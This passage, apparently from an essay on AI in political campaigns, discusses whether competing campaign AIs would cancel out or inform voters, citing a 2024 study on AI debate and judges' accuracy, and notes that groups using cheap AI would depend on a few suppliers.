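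No published trial appears to have let rival campaigns' AIs compete for the same voters. If both were equally good, their effects on the vote might largely cancel out, as the effects of television ads often do. Voters might even end up better informed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models argue for opposing answers to the same question, and judges chose the correct answer more often when the models were more persuasive. But those questions had a correct answer, and the judges heard both sides, whereas a voter may talk to only one campaign's AI.

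Even if everyone had equal access to AI, the companies that supply it would still control what it will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals, but those groups would depend on the same few suppliers as everyone else.
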